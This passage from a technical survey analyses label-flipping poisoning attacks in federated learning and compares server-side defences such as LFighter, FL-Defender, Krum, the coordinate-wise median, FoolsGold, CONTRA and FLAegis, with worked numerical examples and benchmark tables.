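### How the signature changes over the rounds

In an untrained model that gives ten classes equal probability, every example produces an error of length 0.95, whatever its label. If a tenth of the source-class examples are flipped, the stand-off calculation gives a malicious error of 1.27 and an honest error of 0.14 once the model has settled. Most of the contrast therefore comes from the honest clients learning the class, which shrinks their error to about a seventh of its initial size, while the malicious error grows by only a third.

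Jebreel and colleagues tracked gradient sizes during training with 10% and 30% of clients malicious, on IID digit data and on CIFAR-10 data divided unequally among clients. As they had expected, the rows for the source and target classes had larger gradients than the other rows throughout.

Their own comparison of one client shows that this need not hold for every client, because the source and target rows did not stand out in the clean run. If we divide the squared norms evenly among the rows, the clean run has about 17 for each source or target row and 20 for each other row. In the flipped run, the values are about 46 and 23.

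Tolpegin and colleagues looked at the source row alone and plotted the updates from rounds 10 to 200 together. The malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster at malicious shares from 2% to 20%, on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, even though honest updates change as the model improves, which could have mixed the two groups together. At 2% there was only one malicious client, and the server selected it in about a tenth of the rounds, so its cluster consisted of about 19 updates from the same device. Pooling rounds gives a server more updates to compare than any single round does.

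### Pretrained models and low-rank updates

Most of these experiments trained small networks from random parameters. Clients that fine-tune a pretrained model begin with a low loss on most correctly labelled examples, so a flipped example should stand out from the first round. If they train only the output layer, the shift is also confined to that layer.

In a recent measurement of this kind, Perifanis and Pavlidis had the server compute its own update from 1,000 clean examples in every round and take the cosine similarity between that update and each client's. Over 50 rounds, honest clients averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, and clients that flipped labels averaged between 0.23 and 0.29. Updates from the malicious clients still pointed partly in the same direction as the server's, because most of their examples had correct labels.

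The flips may not have caused the whole difference. When only one client was malicious, it relabelled 31 of about 1,200 examples and scored 0.234. Three other clients, who together relabelled about a fifth of their examples, scored 0.227. Since the clients' data were non-IID, the lone client may have scored low partly because of its mix of classes.

Large models are often fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product BA of two small trainable matrices. If G is the gradient of the full matrix, then

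gradient of B = G Aᵀ

gradient of A = Bᵀ G

In an output layer, a flip changes only the source and target rows of G, so the gradient of B changes only in those rows, by Aa in the source row and −Aa in the target row. A has no rows for individual classes, so the flip affects the whole matrix. When B starts at zero, as it usually does, the first training step changes only B.

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes federated systems in which clients upload A and B and the server aggregates each separately, so a server could inspect B on its own. The attackers in that paper manipulate the matrices directly instead of flipping labels. Many systems also place the adapters in inner layers, where even B has no row for "dog" or "cat". There appear to be no published measurements of flipped labels in low-rank updates, so it is unclear how visible the attack is there.

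## Detectors that inspect the output layer

A server that inspects only the output layer examines a few thousand numbers per client instead of millions. It still has to find the source and target rows without knowing which classes the attacker chose, and decide which clients to exclude. Published detectors differ mainly in how they handle these two steps.

### A second cluster in the source row

Tolpegin and colleagues proposed a detector alongside their attack experiments. It pools the updates of many rounds:

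1. Choose the rounds to examine and a class that might be the source class.
2. For every client in those rounds, subtract the global model from the client's model and keep only the row of the suspected class.
3. Standardise the collected rows, so that every parameter has a mean of zero and a variance of one.
4. Reduce each row to two numbers with principal component analysis.
5. Plot the results.

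The published algorithm ends with the plot, so a person has to decide whether the points form two clusters and which cluster comes from malicious clients. The server can then ignore or block those clients. The clusters are easy to see in all eight published plots, but Tolpegin and colleagues did not count how many malicious clients the method would miss or how many honest ones it would block.

If the server does not suspect a particular class, it can test every class in turn, with ten runs for ten classes. It does not need to know the target class, because relabelling dogs changes the "dog" row whatever the new label is. The "cat" row changes by the opposite amount, so a dog-to-cat attack should produce a second cluster in two of the ten plots, and a second cluster in only one plot is less convincing evidence of an attack.

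Step 2 of the printed algorithm oddly loads the global model that the clients received, but then subtracts the one the server computed from their replies. If the code does the same, it measures each client against the average of its round. This removes anything the clients in a round all share, including the general progress of training, and might help explain why updates from 190 different rounds still formed two clean clusters.

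The method needs no clean data. Pooling updates across rounds delays detection, so the attack continues while the server collects them. Tolpegin and colleagues consider this acceptable because their models recovered once the malicious clients had gone. The method also assumes that honest clients form a single cluster. This is reasonable for IID data, the only kind they tested, but clients whose data contains unusually many dogs could form a separate cluster.

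### How LFighter picks the classes and the cluster

Jebreel and colleagues automated both decisions in their 2022 preprint. The journal version, *LFighter* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024), gave the detector its name. The two abstracts describe the same steps and make the same claims in almost the same words. The details and figures below come from the preprint.

In every round, the server does the following:

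1. It subtracts each client's model from the global model and divides by the learning rate, which gives a vector that can stand in for a gradient. It keeps only the output layer.
2. It computes the norm of each class's row for each client and adds up the norms over all clients. It treats the two classes with the largest sums as the source and target classes.
3. It joins each client's two rows into one vector and splits the clients into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around the nearest of two centres.
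4. It gives each cluster a score and discards all updates in the cluster with the lower score.
5. It applies FedAvg to the remaining updates.

The score combines the size of a cluster with how widely its members spread:

score = (clients in the cluster / all clients) × (mean largest angle)

The server computes the mean largest angle by finding the largest angle between each client's vector and any other in its cluster, then averaging these angles over the cluster. A small or tightly packed cluster gets a low score. Jebreel and colleagues expect malicious clients to be in the minority and to resemble one another.

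The server needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the proportion of clients that are malicious, but the preprint assumes that at most half of the clients that hold the source class are malicious. This procedure is for IID and moderately non-IID data, and a separate variant handles clients that hold only one class each.

### A worked example of the score

Suppose there are eight clients, three of them malicious, and the vectors have two dimensions, so we can describe each by its angle. The honest vectors point to −20°, 0°, 15°, 40° and 60°, and the malicious ones to 130°, 140° and 145°.

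| Cluster | Largest angle for each client | Mean | Share of clients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80°, 60°, 45°, 60°, 80° | 65° | 5/8 | 40.6 |
| Malicious | 15°, 10°, 15° | 13.3° | 3/8 | 5.0 |

The malicious cluster has the lower score, so the server discards it. In general, if m is the malicious share and k-means has separated the two groups correctly, the server discards the right cluster when

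malicious mean angle / honest mean angle < (1 − m) / m

When 10% of clients are malicious, the server can still identify the malicious cluster if it is almost nine times as wide as the honest one. At 40%, the malicious cluster can be up to one and a half times as wide. At 50%, the clusters contain equal numbers of clients, so the server is right only if the malicious clients are more alike than the honest ones. Above 50%, the rule can still work if the malicious clients are much more alike. With the angles in the example, it would work with five honest clients and as many as 24 malicious ones, though in practice a larger group would also spread more widely.

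The decision is all or nothing, so if the scores are reversed, the server discards every honest update and averages only the malicious ones.

The server always discards a client that k-means puts in a cluster by itself. The only angle in that cluster is the client's angle with itself, which is zero, so the cluster's score is also zero. If an honest client is isolated this way because its data is very unusual, the server discards it and keeps all the malicious clients for that round.

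K-means also produces two clusters whether or not there are two groups, so LFighter discards some clients even when no client has flipped labels. This should do little harm with IID data, because the remaining clients hold similar examples, but it could matter more when there are few clients. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws 5 at random per round, about 31% of rounds contain no malicious client and about 5% contain a malicious majority. In the CIFAR-10 and IMDB benchmarks, all 20 clients trained in every round, so random selection didn't produce such rounds.

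Step 2 can also choose the wrong classes. Jebreel and colleagues trained one client with clean labels and then with flipped ones. If every client resembled that one, the source and target rows would have the largest sums only when more than about 12% of clients were malicious. Below that share, the server would look for clusters in rows that the attack had barely changed. The real threshold is probably lower, because the two rows did stand out when Jebreel and colleagues tracked a whole training run with 10% malicious clients. They did not test smaller shares.

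### LFighter against other defences

Jebreel and colleagues compared LFighter with plain FedAvg and several other defences, with 0% to 50% of clients malicious. Among those defences, the median and the trimmed mean limit the effect of extreme values in each parameter separately. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to others, and FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are suspiciously similar.

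The tests covered three datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 100 clients trained a small network and the attackers relabelled sevens as ones. On CIFAR-10, 20 clients trained ResNet18 and the attackers relabelled dogs as cats. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, 20 clients trained a language network and the attackers relabelled positive reviews as negative. The tests used both IID and moderately non-IID versions of the image data, but only an IID version of the reviews.

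The preprint shows recall and attack success only in graphs, but it gives exact figures for stability, measured as the standard deviation of source-class recall over all training rounds divided by mean recall. Lower values mean more stable recall. Under FedAvg without an attack, the value lies between 0.08 and 0.14. Each cell below gives the values at malicious shares of 40% and 50%, in that order.

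| Benchmark | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.31 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.56 | 0.11 / 0.29 | 6.39 / 6.34 | 0.11 / 0.21 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.44 / 3.14 | 1.35 / 2.75 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.26 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.45 | 1.25 / 6.33 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.14 / 0.24 |
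| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.54 | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.17 |
| IMDB | 0.35 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.84 | 0.27 / 0.84 | undefined | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.10 |

Multi-Krum's value on IMDB is undefined because source-class recall was zero in every round.

LFighter has little advantage on easy data. On IID digits, every defence except FoolsGold protected the model very well up to a malicious share of 40%, and even FedAvg did well. At 50%, only multi-Krum and LFighter still worked. On the film reviews, FoolsGold and LFighter performed almost equally. With only two classes, the attack involves both rows of the output layer, so selecting the relevant rows gains nothing.

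LFighter's clearest lead is on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, where all the other methods deteriorated as the malicious share grew. On the IID version, FoolsGold was generally an effective defence, according to the preprint, but at a 40% malicious share its recall fluctuated more than that of undefended FedAvg.

The comparison at 50% is not quite fair to the other methods. Multi-Krum can tolerate at most 8 malicious clients out of 20 (40%), and at 50% the median has no honest majority to rely on, while LFighter can use the similarity of the malicious clients as a tie-breaker.

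Even so, its results at 50% look imperfect. Jebreel and colleagues write that on IID CIFAR-10 it excluded all attackers and kept all honest clients even at this share. But the stability measure rose from 0.14 to 0.24 between 40% and 50%, which suggests that the server discarded the wrong cluster in some rounds. On non-IID CIFAR-10 it rose only from 0.15 to 0.17, and the two versions of MNIST show the same difference. The scoring rule would explain this, because at 50% the two clusters are the same size and the server can choose between them only by their spread, but honest clients with IID data also send similar updates.

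Without an attack, LFighter was about as stable as FedAvg, so discarding honest clients did little harm in these benchmarks. It took about as long to run as the median and the trimmed mean on the small network, and FoolsGold was the only faster defence on the large ones.

### FL-Defender's weights

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer avoid having to find the source and target classes. FL-Defender uses the whole output layer, but compares clients by their similarities to one another instead of by their raw gradients:

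1. The server computes the cosine similarity between the output-layer gradients of every pair of clients. Each client then has a list of its similarities to all the others.
2. Principal component analysis reduces each list to two numbers.
3. The median of each number gives a central point.
4. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's two numbers and the central point, and adds the result to the client's running total from earlier rounds.
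5. It subtracts the first quartile of all totals (the value that a quarter of them fall below), sets negative results to zero and divides by the largest. These are the clients' weights in the average.

Step 1 assumes that malicious clients resemble each other and differ from honest clients, so their lists should follow a different pattern. The many output-layer parameters unrelated to the attack have less influence on the lists than on the gradients. In plots of non-IID CIFAR-10 updates, with 4 of 20 clients malicious, these features separated the two groups clearly, whereas reducing the output-layer gradients directly to two components did not.

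A simplified example shows how steps 3 and 4 separate honest clients from malicious ones. Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious and the two groups lie one unit apart along the first component. Principal component analysis normally centers the data at a mean of zero, which places the honest clients at −0.2 and the malicious ones at +0.8. The median is −0.2, so honest clients get a similarity of +1 and malicious ones −1. The result would be the same if the groups lay much closer together, because cosine similarity ignores length. In a round without an attack, the median lies close to zero and its direction depends on chance variation. Summing the scores over many rounds should average out some of this noise.

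The quartile in step 5 determines how many clients the server excludes. With 20 clients and no ties, five fall below it. If four are malicious, the server excludes at least one honest client, and if none is malicious, it excludes five honest ones. In the CIFAR-10 tests without an attack, this barely lowered overall accuracy on IID data, which was 76.8% against 76.9% for FedAvg. On non-IID data, it was 75.0% against 75.9%.

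The design assumes that at most 20% of clients are malicious. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer justify this by arguing that an attacker would have to take over a huge number of phones to control even a small percentage of a system with millions of users. If more than 25% of clients were malicious, some of them would necessarily lie above the quartile. They might still have little influence, because a client's weight depends on how far it exceeds the quartile, and clients just above it get almost no weight.

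The running totals could exclude honest clients when the server draws only a few clients per round. Honest clients gain up to one point each time they take part, so a client that the server rarely selects has a low total however good its data are. It may fall below the quartile and get no weight when the server does select it. This problem could not arise in the published tests because all 20 clients took part in every round.

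The table gives source-class recall in per cent with 4 of 20 clients malicious, averaged over the last ten rounds.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 44.0 | 44.2 | 46.0 |
| Median | 54.2 | 48.8 | 56.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 47.7 | 42.6 | 53.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.9 | 21.5 | 30.4 |
| FoolsGold | 63.0 | 51.1 | 86.4 |
| FL-Defender | 65.1 | 58.1 | 86.4 |

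FoolsGold comes within about two points of FL-Defender on IID images and matches it on reviews. The two methods differ substantially only on the non-IID images. There, the attack also lowers FL-Defender's result by about 8 points from 66.2%, compared with a drop of 2.5 points on the IID images.

The attack success rates include mistakes the model makes even without an attack. With FL-Defender on IID images, the final model classified 15.0% of dogs as cats under attack and 13.1% without one, so the attack added about two percentage points. Under FedAvg, the attack raised the rate from 15.6% to 33.6%.

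LFighter and FL-Defender come from overlapping groups of researchers and use the same CIFAR-10 training set-up, but neither paper compares the two, so it is hard to say which is better at a malicious share of 20%.

### Flips between several pairs of classes

LFighter examines two rows, which makes it suited to detecting attacks that relabel one class as another. An attacker could also flip several pairs of classes at once. Whether this defeats the detector depends on whether all malicious clients flip the same pairs.

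*AntiFLipper* tested a case in which they do, by having 40% of clients swap the labels of five pairs of classes (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9). The table shows overall accuracy in per cent, averaged over all training rounds.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Tolpegin and colleagues | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 51.9 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 54.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 47.2 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

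Both detectors still worked, although neither was designed for five flipped pairs. This makes sense because the attack changes all ten rows in the same way for every malicious client, so a detector finds those clients grouped together whichever rows it examines. Multi-Krum did equally well on IID MNIST but reached only 32.9% on CIFAR-10, so the attack was not trivial to stop on that dataset.

Two details weaken this evidence. *AntiFLipper* describes LFighter as reweighting updates by their distance from a centre, which sounds more like FL-Defender, so the experiment may not have used LFighter's own rule. The detector of Tolpegin and colleagues originally had no decision rule, so the experiment must have used one added later.

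In the same experiments, however, both detectors were slower than FedAvg. On MNIST with 100 clients, the server needed about 120 milliseconds per round for LFighter, 161 for the method of Tolpegin and colleagues, and 5 for FedAvg. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the times were 468, 355 and 51 milliseconds. None of these times is long compared with local training, but they would add up in a system with many thousands of clients.

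Detection is harder when an attacker's clients flip different pairs of labels. Suppose some malicious clients relabel dogs as cats and others relabel airplanes as birds. If LFighter selects the "dog" and "cat" rows, the airplane flippers look like honest clients and their updates stay in the average. In a later round, the "airplane" and "bird" rows may have the largest norms, and the server may discard the airplane flippers instead. The dog flippers' updates would then be averaged in again, because LFighter keeps no record of earlier rounds.

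The two largest sums could also belong to different pairs, for example to "dog" and "bird". The shifts of the two malicious groups are then perpendicular, because one group changes only the "dog" row and the other only the "bird" row. K-means makes only two clusters from the three groups of clients. If it puts all malicious clients together, their mean largest angle could be close to 90°. With an honest mean of 65°, as in the earlier example, and a malicious share of 40%, the malicious cluster would score 36 and the honest one 39, so the server would narrowly discard the malicious cluster. At 45%, the scores would be 40.5 and 35.8, and the server would discard the honest clients.

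FL-Defender should work better when attackers flip different pairs of classes, since it uses every row of the output layer and doesn't select particular classes. But its two components may not capture several malicious groups that differ from one another. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer tested only one pair at a time.

*A defense method against multi-label poisoning attacks in federated learning* (Ma, Zhao and Tian, 2025) addresses attacks that flip several classes. Its method also extracts the gradients of the output neurons and clusters the clients, but it combines several metrics to decide which clients are malicious. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness than existing defences on image datasets (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) and network traffic datasets (NSL-KDD and CICIDS-2017), especially when the malicious share is high. The network traffic tests are useful because nearly all the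 other evidence comes from small images.

### Other ways to separate the clients

Several newer detectors still inspect the output layer but replace the clustering step. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for systems that classify road conditions, adds up the magnitudes of each output neuron's changes over all clients, much as LFighter does. It then separates the clients with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters and gives each client a probability of belonging to each. According to *FedTrident*, this makes detection more stable when honest and malicious updates are hard to tell apart. A server could also use these probabilities to keep doubtful clients in the average, which k-means doesn't allow because it assigns every client fully to one cluster.

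According to *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, Erbil and Gursoy reduce selected parameters to a few dimensions and apply X-means, a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters from the data instead of fixing it in advance. In principle, such a method can find a single cluster when there is no attack, or three when attackers flip different pairs of labels. It identified 95% of malicious updates in the best case, but that figure means little without the share of honest updates it wrongly flagged.

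According to *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks*, FLGT derives a trust signal from the similarities between clients' last-layer updates and uses it to find and rescale suspicious updates, so it doesn't have to discard a whole cluster. An honest client flagged by mistake then loses some of its influence rather than all of it, but a malicious client that the server has correctly identified may also keep some.

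Changing the clustering algorithm leaves the assumption about how attackers behave in place. *GShield* (2025), for example, still models an attacker who relabels every example of one source class as one target class. Attackers who do this produce the compact cluster that these detectors look for, but they could vary their flips. One malicious client could relabel all its dogs as cats, another only half of them, and a third could relabel its dogs as horses. All three would still train the model to misclassify dogs, but their updates would be less alike, so a rule that treats the denser cluster as malicious would be less reliable.

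## Detectors that compare whole updates with each other

A server can compare clients' updates as long lists of numbers, without using the structure of the model. Krum, multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean reject or limit updates that lie far from the others. FoolsGold and CONTRA instead penalise updates that lie too close together, because clients with the same false objective tend to send similar updates.

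### Krum and multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum to tolerate machines that may fail in any way, known as Byzantine failures. They first proved that no weighted average withstands even one such machine, because an attacker who knows the other updates can calculate a vector that moves the average to any point. A client that only flips labels cannot choose its update directly, because its training program computes it.

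Krum replaces the average with the update of a single client. Suppose there are n clients, and the server wants protection against up to f malicious ones:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

With 20 clients and f = 4, each score covers the 14 nearest neighbours. If it covered all the other updates, attackers could cooperate. Some would send extremely distant updates to move the centre of the whole group, and another would submit an update at that centre and have it selected.

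Multi-Krum keeps several updates instead of one. In a common version, the server removes the f updates with the highest scores and averages the others. Both Krum and multi-Krum need a value for f in advance, and Krum's proof requires 2f + 2 < n, so fewer than half of the clients can be malicious. Bareilles (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, shows that multi-Krum's theoretical robustness bounds are never worse than Krum's and are better in realistic conditions.

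Krum's guarantee also requires honest updates to be very similar. They must come from the same distribution, and their typical distance from the true gradient, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f, must be smaller than the gradient's length. For n = 20 and f = 4 the factor is about 9.5, so honest updates may deviate by only about a tenth of that length. Larger batches reduce the deviation, but they don't remove differences between clients with non-IID data. Even when these conditions hold, Krum guarantees only that its average output points broadly in the right direction, and a model trained on such updates can still learn to classify dogs as cats.

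The original evidence for Krum concerns direct tampering with updates. In the published version of the paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, some attackers send the opposite of the gradient, multiplied by a large factor. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) lists "Gaussian" and "omniscient" workers as the attackers that Krum resists. Tests of Krum against label flipping came from later papers, most of which presented a rival method.

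### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value that the clients sent for each parameter. The trimmed mean removes a fraction β of the values from each end of the range and averages the rest.

Suppose five clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9 for one parameter. The plain mean is 1.96, the median is 0.2, and the trimmed mean with β = 0.2 is 0.23. The median requires no estimate of the malicious share, but it requires a majority of clients to be honest. For the trimmed mean, the server must choose β, and if β is smaller than the malicious share, some extreme values can remain in the average.

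Yin and colleagues derived how quickly the error shrinks with more data. If a share α of K clients is malicious and each client holds N examples, the error of the trimmed mean is, up to constants and logarithms, of the order

α / √N + 1 / √(NK)

The median has an additional term of 1/N. Adding clients reduces only the second term, so the malicious clients' effect remains no matter how many honest clients join, unless each client also brings more examples. For strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, no algorithm can achieve a better rate than the trimmed mean.

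The analysis covers arbitrary messages, including updates from flipped labels, but assumes that all honest data come from one distribution. In label-flipping tests by Jebreel and colleagues, both rules performed worse on non-IID photographs. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves that the plain mean can outperform such rules under some conditions.

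### A small shift in a long update

A numerical example shows why comparing distances between whole updates can miss label flipping. Suppose three of ten clients are malicious and each update has 10,000 coordinates. Honest updates vary independently around a common mean, with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Malicious updates vary in the same way, but the flipped labels add 2 to each of ten coordinates in the source row and subtract 2 from each of ten in the target row.

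| Coordinates compared | Expected squared distance, two honest clients | Standard deviation of that distance | Expected squared distance, honest and malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 20,000 | 283 | 20,080 |
| The 20 in the two rows | 40 | 13 | 120 |

The attack triples the expected squared distance in the two rows. Across the whole update, it adds 80 to the expected squared distance, less than a third of the ordinary variation between pairs of honest clients.

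Krum with f = 3 scores each update by adding up the distances to its five nearest neighbours. A malicious update's score is on average about 0.2% higher than an honest one's, but scores vary by nearly 1% by chance. By a rough estimate, Krum would choose a malicious update in 20% to 25% of rounds, compared with 30% if the server picked a client at random. Multi-Krum would remove three updates, but typically only about one of them would be malicious.

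The median doesn't have this problem, because the other 9,980 coordinates have no effect on the 20 that the attack changes. But within those 20, the malicious values centre on 2 and the honest ones on 0, and with a standard deviation of 1 they overlap. The median and the trimmed mean with β = 0.3 therefore still move by about 0.5 in each affected coordinate, compared with 0.6 for the plain mean. If the attacker could shift the values by 10 instead of 2, the mean would move by 3 and the median by less than 0.6. The median thus defends well against very large false values, which an attacker can easily produce by tampering with his update but not by changing labels.

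### FoolsGold and clients that are too similar

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, considered an attacker who joins training under many false identities, known as sybils. They first showed that this attack requires little when the data are non-IID. Ten honest clients trained a digit classifier, each holding images of a single digit. Malicious clients then joined with images of ones labelled as sevens.

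The attack success rate was 35.9% with one malicious client and 96.2% with two. With two, the model recognised no 1s correctly. Only one honest client held correctly labelled 1s, so two sybils had twice its influence, and the nine other honest clients made little difference.

Multi-Krum did especially badly in this setting, even though Fung and colleagues gave it the exact number of sybils. It removed honest clients because they held different digits and their updates lay far apart, while the sybils' updates lay close together.

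FoolsGold uses the same similarity as evidence against the sybils:

1. For each client i, the server adds up all the updates the client has sent so far, giving a total H_i.
2. It computes the cosine similarity c_ij between the totals of every pair of clients, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It can give more weight to the parameters that matter most to the model.
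3. It finds v_i, each client's highest similarity with any other client.
4. If v_j is larger than v_i, it multiplies c_ij by v_i / v_j. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
5. It sets a_i = 1 − (highest remaining c_ij) and divides every a_i by the largest one.
6. It replaces a_i with κ · (ln(a_i / (1 − a_i)) + 0.5), where κ is a constant, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. This is the weight of the client's update.

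The totals in step 1 help because random batches can make two sybils' updates look different in any single round, and these differences partly cancel over time. Step 6 makes the weights more extreme. At κ = 1, any a_i below 0.38 becomes 0 and any a_i above 0.62 becomes 1.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 with each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.4 with both and less with everyone else. Pardoning lowers the honest client's 0.4 to 0.17, so its a_i is 0.83, while each sybil's a_i is 0.05. If another client has an a_i close to 1, the division in step 5 changes these values little. The honest client then gets full weight and the sybils get none.

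The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious, and they can be in the majority. For neural networks, however, Fung and colleagues compared only the output layers. Their other classifiers had a single layer, so the comparison covered the whole model.

### What the 2018 tests found

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold mainly against label flipping and separately against backdoors. Besides digits, they used face photographs, network traffic records and product reviews. They averaged each result over five runs.

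FoolsGold stopped most of the attacks, including the largest, in which 990 sybils relabelled ones as sevens against only 10 honest clients. Without step 6, that attack succeeded, because so many sybils can overwhelm the model even if each keeps only a small weight. Without pardoning, the server wrongly penalised honest clients in the network traffic test. The main experiments left out the accumulated totals and the weighting of parameters, which Fung and colleagues tested separately. Sybils that mixed correct and flipped examples and trained on one example at a time got past the defence when it didn't use the totals.

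They also varied how much the clients' data overlapped, from one class per client to a uniform sample of all classes. With five sybils and ten honest clients, the attack success rate stayed below 1% in every combination, for both digits and faces.

Comparing clients in pairs takes extra computation and memory. FoolsGold took less than 1.5 seconds with 50 clients, but *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients and the server must hold all their models in memory. The number of comparisons in Krum also grows quadratically.

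### Similar honest clients and lone attackers

FoolsGold's server can detect that two clients send similar updates, but it can't determine the reason, so two honest clients whose owners photograph the same things may look like sybils. An honest client can also resemble the attackers if it holds examples of the target class, as happened when Jebreel and colleagues gave each client a single class.

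The division in step 5 sometimes protects similar honest clients. If ten honest clients all have a similarity of 0.8 with one another, each has an a_i of 0.2. Dividing by the largest value turns them all into 1, so every client keeps full weight. But if the tenth client has unusual data and a similarity of only 0.3 with the others, its a_i is 0.89 after pardoning. The values for the other nine become 0.2 / 0.89, or about 0.23, which step 6 turns into 0, so the server trains only on the unusual client's update.

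FoolsGold calculates weights the same way if the unusual client is malicious. A lone attacker shares its false objective with no other client, so FoolsGold has no basis for reducing its weight. FoolsGold may also exclude the honest majority because their updates resemble one another. In the 2018 tests, it performed worst against single attackers. In the network traffic test with one attacker, it also penalised an honest client by wrongly treating it as the attacker's partner.

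Fung and colleagues suggested combining FoolsGold with multi-Krum set to f = 1. The combination stopped five sybils and a lone attacker at the same time, while each method alone missed one of the two attacks. But the lone attacker in this test tampered with its update directly, sending a vector that pointed straight at its goal. A single client that had only flipped labels could be much harder for multi-Krum to find, for the reason given in the numerical case above.

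### CONTRA's reputation scheme

In *CONTRA*, Awan, Luo and Li (2021) tested older defences against label flipping before proposing their own. They used MNIST digits and 100 clients, chose the source and target classes at random, and made 5%, 10%, 33% or 50% of the clients malicious. They also varied how unevenly the classes were spread across clients, which produced more realistic mixtures than one digit per client.

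With non-IID data, Krum allowed attack success rates of roughly 70% to 90%. The clustering method of Tolpegin and colleagues, which had worked on IID data, could not separate malicious clients from honest ones. FoolsGold did well on non-IID data but lost substantial accuracy on IID data, where it penalised honest clients for sending similar updates.

This is consistent with the low attack success rates that Fung and colleagues reported for IID data. Excluding honest clients discards their examples and can lower accuracy, but it doesn't make the model confuse the source class with the target class.

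Awan and colleagues report that the attack lowered the accuracy of plain FedAvg from 90% to 76.81%. Misclassifying every image of one digit would lower accuracy by only about ten points, so the model must have misclassified more images of other digits too. This suggests that the attack was less selective than most flips of a single pair.

CONTRA uses cosine similarity to assess the credibility of each client's parameters in every round. It also raises or lowers each client's reputation based on current and past contributions. This reputation records the server's past assessments, whereas FoolsGold keeps a running total of the updates. In principle, an honest client that looks suspicious in one round can recover its reputation later. However, an honest client whose data always resemble another's could keep losing reputation, and CONTRA may miss a lone attacker because no accomplice sends similar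 updates.

Awan and colleagues designed CONTRA to defend against label flipping and backdoors. They report that, compared with an existing defence, it reduced the attack success rate by 70% and the loss of model performance by 50%.

### FLAegis and the cost of false alarms

*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) combines detection with a robust aggregator. The server divides the range of weight values into 45 equal bands and replaces every weight in a client's model with the symbol for its band. It then computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients and applies spectral clustering, which can find the number of groups from the data. If there is more than one group, the server uses k-means to split the clients into two groups and discards the smaller one.

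For each parameter, FLAegis estimates the value around which the remaining clients' updates are most concentrated, and uses it instead of the mean.

Mármol Campos and colleagues tested this on FEMNIST, which has 62 classes of handwritten digits and letters. The data were non-IID because each of the 50 clients held characters from a different source. The table gives their label-flipping results in per cent. In the last row, plain averaging replaces the robust aggregator after detection.

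| Malicious share | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients classified correctly | 76.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model accuracy, FLAegis | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Model accuracy, plain averaging | 84.4 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 84.9 |

FLAegis found every malicious client but also raised many false alarms when there was no attack. Its detection accuracy was then 76.5%, so the server wrongly excluded almost 12 of the 50 honest clients on average. This reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, perhaps because the other clients held similar characters. It could reduce accuracy more if the excluded clients were the only ones with a rare class.

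Most of the method's complexity was unnecessary against label flipping. Detection was still perfect without the conversion to symbols at every share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%, and plain averaging was slightly better than the robust aggregator once those clients were removed. The conversion and the robust aggregator helped more against attackers who tampered with their updates.

It is also unclear how hard the flips were to detect. The paper's text describes flipping as changing a source class into another class, but a diagram caption describes the attacker as altering labels at random. If malicious clients randomised most of their labels, their whole updates would differ greatly from honest ones. Relabelling just one of the 62 classes would change an update much less, so the perfect scores may not apply to targeted attacks.

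Mármol Campos and colleagues compared FLAegis with three other detectors, SignGuard, FedDMC and LoMar, but not with Krum, the median or FoolsGold. Under label flipping, SignGuard classified 85% to 90% of clients correctly, but a detector that never flags anyone would classify 90% correctly when a tenth of the clients are malicious.

### Comparing the rules across benchmarks

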